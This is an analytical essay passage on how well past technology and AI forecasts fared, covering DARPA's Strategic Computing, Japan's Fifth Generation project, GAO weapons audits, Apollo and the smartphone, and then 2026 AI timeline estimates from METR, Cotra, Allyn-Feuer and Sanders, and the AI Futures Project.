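Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of on a model or an argument, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures.

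| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts differ, but this doesn't show that any group knew more, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1970, 1990 and 2010, equal numbers of people predicted that AI would arrive in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, all the 1970 predictions have failed, along with the 10- and 20-year predictions from 1990. Only a fifth of the failed predictions are 30-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. Failed predictions therefore tend to have shorter horizons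 even when forecasters' habits don't change. If the failed predictions have the same mix of horizons as the whole collection, newer forecasters must have chosen different horizons from older ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

AI Impacts cleaned the MIRI dataset of AI predictions by removing duplicates, surveys and predictions about other things, and adding some that were missing, which left 65. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, forecasts from before and after 2000 had similar horizons, but all six from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). People gave dates about a decade later in surveys than similar people did in public statements. The collection is also narrow, since Muehlhauser counts 46 of the 65 as coming from the earliest AI scientists, one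 circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews.

The cluster around 20 years survives these corrections in a looser form, but it does not prove that such forecasts are worthless, as people often claim. If AI depends on a breakthrough that has the same chance of arriving each year until it happens, the expected wait never shrinks, so a sensible forecaster could say "20 years" in 1960 and again in 1990. Decades without the breakthrough should have led that forecaster to lower the estimated yearly chance somewhat, but not to abandon the method. A forecast of "20 years" made in 2010 meant 2030, which no longer looks foolish.

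Armstrong and Sotala also separated forecasts of "grind", meaning steady work whose pace people can estimate, from forecasts of insight. Their example of an insight that nobody could sensibly date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though they thought the problem's age hinted that a proof was probably not close. One rule of thumb gives a problem that has been open for 153 years an 8% chance of being solved in the next 14. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 14 years after Armstrong and Sotala wrote. One outcome with an 8% chance doesn't discredit the rule, and mathematicians had given no better forecast. But part of the insight came from a machine whose abilities had grown with computing power and money, so a forecaster who watched only the mathematicians would have missed the most useful trend.

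## Programmes and products that needed several advances together

Most people who predicted thinking machines never listed the advances they were counting on. Governments that paid for such machines in the 1980s had to list them to divide up the money. Their plans let us check each advance separately and ask whether a programme fell short because an advance was missing or because nobody could make the advances work together.

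### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, began a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the final cost as $1,000,417,775.68. DARPA commissioned the book, but it is hardly an official account, because the agency argued with Roland and Shiman over who would control its conclusions and stopped paying before they finished.

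Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid, with services for researchers at the base, then chips and computers, then AI software, and military applications at the top. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, did not think Congress would fund a programme presented that way. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that Cooper promised particular applications because a bigger budget depended on it, although Kahn thought the technology too uncertain for such promises. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the history, lists three applications: a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, software to help the Navy manage battles, and robot vehicles for the Army. The plan was therefore partly a way to win funding, and the researchers may have believed in it less than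 Congress did.

The AI software was to include expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The table is based on Roland and Shiman's account of how each part turned out.

| Planned advance | Result by 1993 |
|---|---|
| Services for researchers, such as making small batches of chips | Worked well |
| Parallel computers, with many processors sharing a problem | Faster than expected, but very hard to program |
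| Speech recognition | Met or beat the 1983 goals |
| Understanding ordinary language | Met or beat the 1983 goals |
| Expert systems | Custom-built ones worked; nobody produced the general-purpose version |
| Computer vision | No method that reliably made sense of a scene |

Of the three applications, only the Navy's succeeded. By the late 1980s the Navy was using two expert systems heavily for planning. The pilot's associate and the land vehicle both ended early, though each produced some useful components.

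Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection", which describes the expert systems well. Researchers already had programs that pooled their findings on a shared "blackboard", linked rules into chains, or reasoned from uncertain facts, but they could not combine these abilities in a single package that would work for any subject. The parallel computers did not fit the AI software either, because they were good at problems that divide into many pieces, while most AI programs of the time worked one step at a time.

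The land vehicle had the simpler problem of inadequate computer vision, and better coordination would not have supplied the missing method. The Navy's planners did not need computer vision, and custom-built expert systems were good enough for them. In this small sample, applications did well if they did not need the parts that failed.

A part could also meet its own target and still not be ready for the system. In 1989 a speech recogniser called Sphinx recognised a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to normal speed. But the speech programme still could not handle noise or stress, which are both common in a fighter cockpit.

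DARPA's computers improved faster than planned, but vision and general-purpose expert systems did not keep pace. This is evidence against the view that a common driver advances all the parts together. In the spring of 1991 two of the machines DARPA had backed set speed records within two months of each other, at 5.2 and then 8.6 billion calculations a second. Moravec would have answered that even these computers were thousands of times too slow, and later events partly support him. In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 212-kilometre desert course in a race that DARPA organised. They had much faster computers, but they also relied on laser rangefinders and satellite positioning, which let them avoid some of the vision problem.

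Poor management may have contributed. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 took up much of one director's time. Cooper had to give up the work on gallium arsenide chips when missile defence research left the agency, and a programme manager kept computer networking out of the plan until late in the decade. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the history, offers a different explanation, that it was too early for many of the goals. This seems more accurate for vision, since speech recognition did well under the same managers and cuts.

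A later application, a planning tool called DART, was very successful. It worked out how to load and route ships and aircraft for a military deployment in hours instead of days or weeks. The Army used it in 1990 to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman report a claim that this use alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. DARPA added DART, which was not in the 1983 plan, after seeing which parts worked. Kahn had wanted to choose applications this way from the start.

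### Japan's Fifth Generation project

DARPA won its money partly by pointing to Japan, where the Ministry of International Trade and Industry had started a ten-year project in 1982 on what it called fifth-generation computers. The ministry spent roughly $400 million on the project. According to Roland and Shiman, much of the motive was machine translation.

Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, built it around logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. One family of languages would connect the hardware to the applications. Parts designed around the same language should fit together, so this was a sensible precaution against the integration trouble DARPA later had.

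| Planned advance | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|
| Parallel computers making 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second | Several built, the fastest near the bottom of that range |
| A logic language and operating system for them | Built and working, with few users outside the project |
| Very large stores of knowledge | Database software, but nothing like the store first described |
| Translation and conversation in ordinary language | Experimental programs only |
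| Understanding speech and pictures | Largely dropped or left to other projects |

The parts did work together. Researchers used the new machines to run a legal reasoning program and a theorem prover that settled some open questions in algebra. But the project never produced the abilities that had made it famous. Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe, two American AI researchers who evaluated it in 1993, found that its leaders had dropped, demoted or handed over most of the early aims for knowledge, language and images, and had concentrated on parallel computing. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations improved so quickly that specialised machines lost most of their advantage. The ministry gave the software away in 1992.

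The project fell short more because it lacked parts it needed than because of any failure to combine them. It had a working foundation but no way to give a computer enough knowledge to translate a newspaper. Roland and Shiman credit the project with strengthening Japan's computing infrastructure, but add that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the same decade.

The Japanese and American programmes both relied heavily on the idea that people could write down what a machine needed to know as explicit facts and rules. This proved far harder than expected and held back both programmes, so they should not be counted as two independent failures.

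### Weapons begun before their technologies were ready

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has reviewed the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year since 2003. It checks whether each weapon's critical technologies were mature when development began, meaning that they had been shown to work in the conditions where they would be used. A weapon with immature technologies still depends on advances that have not been made. GAO counts the immature technologies in individual weapons, but its overall comparison only separates weapons that had some from weapons that had none, so it doesn't show how weapons that needed many advances compared with those that needed one.

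GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) covers 54 programmes, of which only 15% had all their technologies mature at the start. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) gives a share of 16% for 62 systems.

| Change since the first full estimate | Mature at the start | Immature at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost (2005) | 9% higher | 41% higher |
| Cost per weapon (2005) | Under 1% higher | Nearly 21% higher |
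| Schedule (2005) | 7 months longer | 13 months longer |
| Cost (2007) | 2.6% higher | 32.3% higher |

These figures are especially useful because they measure errors in the original estimates. Ambitious weapons will always cost more than simple ones, but if planners allowed properly for the difficulty, their estimates would be no further off on average. The planners of the immature programmes evidently did not allow enough for it.

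The gap in schedules is much smaller than the gap in costs. This may be partly because programmes spend money to save time, by hiring more engineers or pursuing two designs at once, and partly because many were still unfinished and had not yet reported all their delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes eight programmes that had postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without moving the date for the finished weapon to match.

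Immature technology probably does not explain the whole difference. Judging by the percentages GAO gives with the 2005 delays (9% and 13%), the mature programmes had planned to take about six and a half years and the immature ones more than eight. The immature group was probably attempting bigger projects, which can overrun for other reasons. GAO also warned in 2007 that overruns and delays spread through networks of weapons that depend on one another, so problems with any one weapon can upset a convergence forecast about the whole network.

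More recent figures suggest that joining parts is difficult. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) identifies three practices with a statistically significant link to better results, and starting with mature technologies is not one of them. One of the three is testing a connected prototype of the whole system before the critical design review, which is usually about midway through development. Schedules grew by 13.3% in programmes that did this and by 43.2% in those that did not. The other two are completing an early design review before development starts and releasing at least 90% of the drawings by the critical design review. Easy projects can do all of these things sooner, so the figures don't prove that an early prototype would help a hard one, although a prototype does expose problems that tests of separate parts cannot.

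By July 2026 GAO was following 104 weapon programmes with a planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion. The major programmes were expected to take just over 12 years on average from their start to a first usable weapon. The Pentagon has created a fast track for weapons that it can prototype or field within five years, but of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when they joined. Of eight such programmes still on the track, seven had technologies that needed more work.

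Eleven other programmes joined the fast track without identifying any critical technologies, so nobody could estimate the combined chance of the advances they needed. The Army put a new infantry vehicle, the XM30, on the fast track in 2018 and did not list its critical technologies until seven years later, when several turned out to be immature.

GAO's example of a fast-track success is the F-15EX fighter, a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. It began with mature technologies and reached full production within five years. The plan to put new engines on the B-52 bomber is now due to take 14 years from its start to first use, even though closely related engines already power business jets. Fitting an existing engine to a bomber built in the early 1960s is evidently a large job in itself.

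### Apollo

When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land someone on the Moon before the end of the decade, the United States had 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight. NASA needed a far larger rocket, a small and reliable guidance computer, a lander, spacesuits for walking on the Moon, a heat shield that could withstand a much faster return, and a way for two spacecraft to meet and dock in orbit. The landing depended on all of these, and NASA landed two astronauts in July 1969, five months before the deadline.

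Few of these advances required a new scientific idea. The laws of motion were centuries old, and engineers had been working on the rocket's main engine since the 1950s. But the burning fuel in that engine sometimes oscillated violently enough to destroy it, and no theory could predict which design would be stable. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the design until the flame settled within a fraction of a second. This took several years and about 2,000 full-scale tests, but they could see whether each change had helped.

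NASA also had enough money to work on everything at once. Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time and employed around 400,000 people at its peak. In the waiting-time model, four advances take about half as long when pursued in parallel as they do one after another, and Apollo is about as close to the parallel case as any real project has come. NASA considered several ways of reaching the Moon before choosing one in 1962, and it practised the riskiest steps separately. By 1966, its Gemini flights had shown that spacecraft could meet and dock, before a lunar lander was ready to try it.

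Early planning aimed for 1967, but NASA's leaders preferred a public deadline with some margin. They needed the margin because a fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts, and no Apollo crew flew until October 1968. If Kennedy had promised 1967, reviewers would now count the most famous success of this kind as a miss.

Kennedy, unlike an ordinary forecaster, was also in a position to make his prediction come true. In September 1969 a presidential task group offered plans for landing people on Mars in the 1980s. Many of the Apollo engineers were available and had just shown their ability, but neither the president nor Congress would fund the plans. Public money had driven the work on Apollo's various parts, and without it, work on most of the parts for a Mars mission slowed at the same time.

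### Computers, telephones and media

For almost thirty years, people repeatedly forecast that computers, telephones and media would merge, a change that no government directed. The last column gives a rough judgment of when ordinary people in rich countries had what each forecast described.

| Forecast | Date given | Widely available |
|---|---|---|
| J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968): online communities of people with shared interests | "In a few years" for computers that beat meeting face to face | 1990s |
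| Alan Kay, *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (1972): the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer under four pounds, for about $500 | None | About 2000, allowing for inflation |
| Nicholas Negroponte of MIT, late 1970s: broadcasting, publishing and computing largely merge | 2000 | 2005 to 2010 |
| AT&T's "You Will" advertisements (1993): distant books on a screen, directions in the car, video calls while travelling, films on demand | None | 2000 to 2012 |
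| Bill Gates, *The Road Ahead* (1995): a "wallet PC" for messages, maps, photographs and payments | No firm date | About 2010 |

All five forecasts were right about the direction, which is a much better record than forecasts of the molecular assembler have. Most gave no date, so they are less impressive as forecasts of timing. Licklider and Taylor were far too early. Negroponte's forecast would just pass the 30% rule that the Tauri Group used if the merger happened in 2006, and just fail if it happened in 2007.

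AT&T's advertisements were accurate about what people would do but often wrong about the equipment they would use. One showed a mother saying goodnight to her baby by video from a phone booth, and another showed a man sending a fax from the beach. Video calls and messages from the beach are now ordinary, but phone booths and fax machines have nearly disappeared. A strict grader would mark both predictions wrong, though the advertisements were selling the service more than the equipment. Companies other than AT&T delivered most of the advertised services.

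### What the smartphone needed

Apple's first attempt at a pocket computer, the Newton, went on sale in 1993 and failed. The company succeeded on its second attempt with the iPhone, which went on sale in 2007.

| Requirement | Newton, 1993 | iPhone, 2007 | Main source of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 20 MHz | 412 MHz | Chip-making |
| Working memory | 640 kilobytes | 128 megabytes | Chip-making |
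| Camera | None | 2 megapixels | Chip-making |
| Wireless data | Optional extras | Mobile network and Wi-Fi | Chip-making, plus masts, radio licences and shared standards |
| Power | Four AAA batteries | Lithium-ion battery | Chemistry |
| Screen | Grey, used with a pen | Colour, used with several fingers | Materials and sensors |
| Entering text | Handwriting recognition | On-screen keyboard that corrects errors | Software and design |
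| Something to connect to | Very little | The web | Millions of other people |

Advances in chip-making drove much of the improvement in all of the first four rows. Working memory grew about 200-fold between the two products. Batteries improved much less, and the lithium-ion cells of 2007 held less than three times as much energy for their weight as the first ones Sony sold in 1991. Chips partly made up for this by doing more work with the same energy, and as long as that continued, the phone's designers did not need a breakthrough in batteries.

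The Newton's best-known fault was its handwriting recognition, which produced such odd results that newspaper cartoonists made fun of it. Apple had treated accurate recognition as a requirement and misjudged how close it was. A much better recogniser followed in 1996, too late to repair the product's reputation, and Apple gave up on the Newton in 1998. The PalmPilot, which went on sale in 1996, removed the requirement by asking users to learn a simplified alphabet that a cheap processor could read, and it sold very well.

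Handwriting recognition was only one of the technologies the Newton lacked. IBM's Simon, sold in 1994, combined a touch screen, a mobile phone and e-mail without relying on handwriting recognition. It lasted about an hour on a charge, cost around $900 with a phone contract, and sold roughly 50,000 units. Even a perfect Newton could not have browsed the web from a café. The Newton's designers were about 14 years early, and the product needed several improvements over that period that Apple could not have made alone.

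Apple wanted an efficient processor for the Newton, so in 1990 it joined two other companies in founding the chip designer ARM. The Newton's successor, the iPhone, ran on an ARM processor. A convergence forecast can get the date wrong and still bring the result closer if people who believed it paid for one of the parts.

Almost every part of the smartphone had customers before anyone built a smartphone. Laptop buyers paid for better screens, camcorder buyers for lithium-ion batteries, buyers of digital cameras and music players for memory, and people making voice calls for most of the radio masts. This is the main difference from the molecular assembler, whose more exotic parts are useless on their own. It probably matters as much as the common driver, because the parts could improve without anyone believing in smartphones.

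### Which cases people remember

Apollo and the smartphone are famous because they succeeded, but few people now remember the nuclear-powered aircraft or Time Warner's interactive television service, which both failed. Kennedy cancelled the aircraft programme in March 1961, two months before he proposed the Moon landing. It had run for 15 years and cost about $1 billion, but engineers had never found a way to make a reactor both light enough to fly and safe enough for the crew. Time Warner opened its television service in Florida in December 1994 and offered films on demand to about 4,000 homes. The set-top equipment was far too expensive to sell widely, and the service closed in 1997. Its managers were right about what viewers wanted, but people who list the successes of digital convergence usually leave them out.

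Judging from the best-known projects can hide a real difference in success rates. Suppose that 100 projects need several advances and 20 succeed, while another 100 need only one and 40 succeed. If people remember half of the successes in the first group and a tenth of the failures, they remember 10 successes and 8 failures. The second group is less striking, so they remember only a tenth of its successes and a twentieth of its failures, or 4 and 3. The remembered success rates are then 56% and 57%, although the true rates are 20% and 40%. A writer who collects notorious failures such as the Fifth Generation project can just as easily create a difference where none exists.

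GAO's reports are less vulnerable to this because its auditors choose programmes mainly by cost, before anyone knows how they will turn out. But the reports include only weapons the Pentagon had already decided to fund. Officials presumably rejected many proposals because too many of the parts were missing, and there is no record of how those proposals would have done.

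## What the record implies for AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters extend a measured trend until it reaches that level. Others list what AI still lacks and judge how likely each item is to arrive by a given date. Past forecasts provide evidence about both methods, but how that evidence applies depends heavily on the level chosen, because AI that can do AI research requires fewer new advances than AI that can do every job.

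### Timelines that extend one trend

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. She estimated how many calculations the training would take, then when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make that many affordable. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, she started by assuming that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each doing about one calculation a second, and in several places multiplied the result by ten to be safe. Training might take as much computation as one brain does in a lifetime, or as much as all animals did during evolution, so her estimates ran from about 10²⁴ calculations to 10⁵⁰.

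If affordable computation grows tenfold every two years, crossing that range takes 52 years. Cotra's central date was about 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040.

Like Cotra, Moravec estimated the cost of the computing and assumed that the necessary discoveries would follow. But he badly underestimated the computing needed for training, which was central to Cotra's calculation. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computing as the lowest figure in her range. GPT-4 did not transform the economy, so at least that figure was too low.

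METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures what they can do rather than what they cost to train. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. The earlier doubling times below come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the latest comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

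| Period | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| As of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The longest time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026, with the later figure measured on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizeable share of computing spending. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

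In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

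If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month (170 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) around October 2028. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, those dates become mid-2028 and mid-2030.

It is much less clear how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace people. Simon and Newell had the same problem with chess, because nobody knew how much speed a champion required. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, once called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. By August 2026, three of its members, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, were unsure which horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any would (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

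The trend also covers only some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to use. METR has also tried tasks that need more judgment. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If judgment improves along with programming, METR's trend is a fair guide to both. If judgment needs a separate advance, using the trend to date general ability amounts to a convergence forecast that omits a required advance.

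### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the contest defined roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the cost limit at $25 an hour and interpreted the definition as requiring large-scale use. Sanders worked at OpenAI, had a doctorate in applied physics and had won prizes in forecasting competitions. He and Allyn-Feuer estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. The last column below is a rough judgment.

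| Step, by 2043 | Paper's figure | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | Strong on checkable desk work, weaker on judgment |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | Companies train a new model in months, mainly for desk work |
| Running costs under $25 an hour | 16% | True of many tasks that models can do; unknown for the rest |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | No robot can do most manual jobs |
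| Enough chips and power | 46% | Growing much faster than the paper expected |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | No government has halted development |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | No such delay so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | China has not invaded Taiwan |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | No new pandemic has held AI back |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | No depression so far |

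The ten figures do multiply to 0.4%. The five for the technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of disruption is 38%.

The 16% for running costs comes from a grid that combines two estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that an AI equal to a person might need anything from a 100,000th of the brain's computation to 100,000 times as much, and they divided this range into ten bands with a 10% chance each. They also gave a 50% chance that computing would become about ten times cheaper, a 40% chance that it would become about a hundred times cheaper, and small chances to other outcomes. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of 15.6%. They counted only these as successes, but several others cost exactly $25 on the paper's figures, and including them would raise the estimate to 25%.

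The estimate for chips and power shows how much dependence can matter. The paper gives a 51% chance of enough chips and a 57% chance of enough power, which multiply to 29%. But both would be hard to supply if AI needed a lot of computing, and easy if it needed little. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore calculated the chance of getting both at each level of need and averaged the results, which gave 46%.

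They also knew about the errors behind the multiple-stage fallacy. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but argued that their steps were general enough to cover many routes and that their later figures assumed a world already on its way to AGI. Such a world would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's, but it would also run higher risks of war and regulation.

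The defence is weakest for the cost step, which is supposed to assume that researchers have already invented the algorithms. They could hardly have developed and tested an AI that needed more than ten brains' worth of computation, because on the paper's figures it would cost about $250,000 an hour to run, even on computers a hundred times cheaper than those of 2023. Yet the grid gives such cases a 40% chance. Removing them raises the step's probability to 26%, or to 42% if a cost of exactly $25 counts as a success.

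The chip estimate has a similar problem. Two of the paper's seven equally likely cases require a billion or more silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Only the highest training estimates require that many, and an AI that expensive to train would probably exceed the $25 limit, which also has to cover training. Without those two cases, the probability of this step rises from 46% to 64%. Together, the two corrections bring the final probability to between 0.9% and 1.5%, so the paper's "less than 1%" still roughly holds.

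A common driver makes more difference. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI takes over much of the research on algorithms, chips and robots well before 2043, and that the five technical steps would then have chances of 95%, 85%, 45%, 90% and 80%. Otherwise their chances would be lower, keeping each step's overall figure where the paper put it. The chance of all five happening rises from 1.1% to 7.9%, and the final answer from 0.4% to 3%. The final answer cannot exceed 6%, however closely the technical steps depend on one another, because the cost step alone has only a 16% chance.

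Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that this calculation counts dependence twice, because they had already allowed for it. They also doubted that AI systems doing research would help much before 2043, since factories take years to build and such systems would probably arrive late in the period. Either way, a critic who wants an answer above 10% has to change the figures for individual steps.

### What has changed since 2023

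Some of those figures are already out of date. The paper called fast learning unlikely because people need 20 or 30 years of sequential experience to master complex jobs. It suggested that AI could get around this by practicing on simulated tasks, learning from huge collections of recorded human work, or running many copies that learn in parallel. AI companies have since used all three methods.

Running costs have also turned out to be low for the tasks that models can do. A model that uses a trillion calculations for each fragment of a word and writes 100 fragments a second does 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a millionth of the paper's lower estimate for the brain. At the paper's 2023 prices, that would cost 25 cents an hour. Real systems cost more, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and companies often run many copies on one job. Even so, the cost is in the paper's most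 favourable band, which the paper gave a 10% chance.

Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips were running at about $16 billion a year in early 2023. The paper described continued growth of 50% a year as an aggressive assumption, but by late 2025 the annual rate was more than $200 billion. Part of that increase reflects higher prices, so the number of chips sold grew less than revenue.

Robots have changed the estimate less. The paper's scenario needs about 40 million a year, and factories make far fewer. The paper also cited driving as evidence that AI's algorithms were still missing something. It lists 31 forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive; 27 had failed and four were not yet due. Eight came from Tesla's chief executive, so the 31 forecasts are far from independent. Waymo now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities, but people still do most of the world's driving.

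Someone might now assign the first three steps probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70%. More than three of the paper's 20 years have also passed without a derailment, which raises the chance of avoiding one from 38% to about 45% if the yearly risk is constant. Together, these changes would raise the final estimate to 7%. Much of the remaining doubt comes from robots and mass production, which the example leaves at 60% and 46%.

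### How the milestone changes the list

Robots and mass production matter only if the forecast includes physical work and wide use. The table uses the paper's original figures and leaves out the steps that easier milestones do not need.

| Milestone by 2043 | Steps dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all work, at $25 an hour | None | 0.4% |
| Non-physical work, at up to five times that cost | Robots; mass production | 2.3% |
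| AI research, at any cost | Robots; mass production; running costs | 9% |

Changing the milestone therefore raises the estimate more than twentyfold, even if beliefs about the technology stay the same. By the paper's own reasoning, the 9% is probably still too low, because automating AI research requires a narrower range of skills than automating all work. There would also be far less time for a war to interrupt a company that automated AI research in 2028.

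The PalmPilot similarly succeeded by dropping the Newton's hardest requirement. But some dropped requirements may come back. If AI researchers are to design better robots, for example, somebody still has to build and test the robots.

### Two forecasts from 2026

Two forecasts published five months apart appear to disagree by more than twenty years.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
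| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
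| The institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the dates are based mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If that share is measured on a multiplicative scale, AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

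Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways, with central dates for automated AI research running from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods start from METR's estimate and others use the AI companies' own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times, so AI's contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.4 times. Outsiders cannot easily narrow these ranges, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

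The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 date applies only if that happens. Treating the medians as one person's forecast gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

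The 2027 forecast concerns AI research alone, so the project's other milestone is a fairer comparison with the 2050 forecast. That milestone is stricter about ability, since it requires AI to beat top experts, yet the project gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028. The panel's milestone has extra conditions, including a limit on cost, agreement among the panel's members, and success in every occupation. If there were 200 occupations, each with an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of success in all of them would be 13%. The chances are far from independent, because one model could work in most occupations, but a few difficult ones could still delay the panel's milestone for years. Even so, these extra conditions don't seem enough to explain a gap of two decades.

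The panel also answered six months before METR published its assessment, and its members seem to have been underestimating the pace already. Their median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would have passed the panel's year-end figure within weeks. This is a reason to expect the panel to bring its dates forward, although underestimating progress on software tasks does not make its members wrong about every office job.

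### The project's marks for its own scenario

The AI Futures Project has made a testable forecast before. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might become superhuman. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The experiments on combined events suggest that people find long, detailed stories like this one too believable.

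AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that when the project graded the scenario's early predictions, it estimated actual progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

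The 65% and the five-month lead measure different things. The 65% summarises a range of early predictions, while the lead comes from one uncertain estimate of how much AI speeds up research. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.7, the lead could disappear. The project graded its own predictions, though it counts in its favour that it published the 65%.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's creators, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, which tracks such changes. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but changes this large suggest that any single date could easily be off by a year or two.

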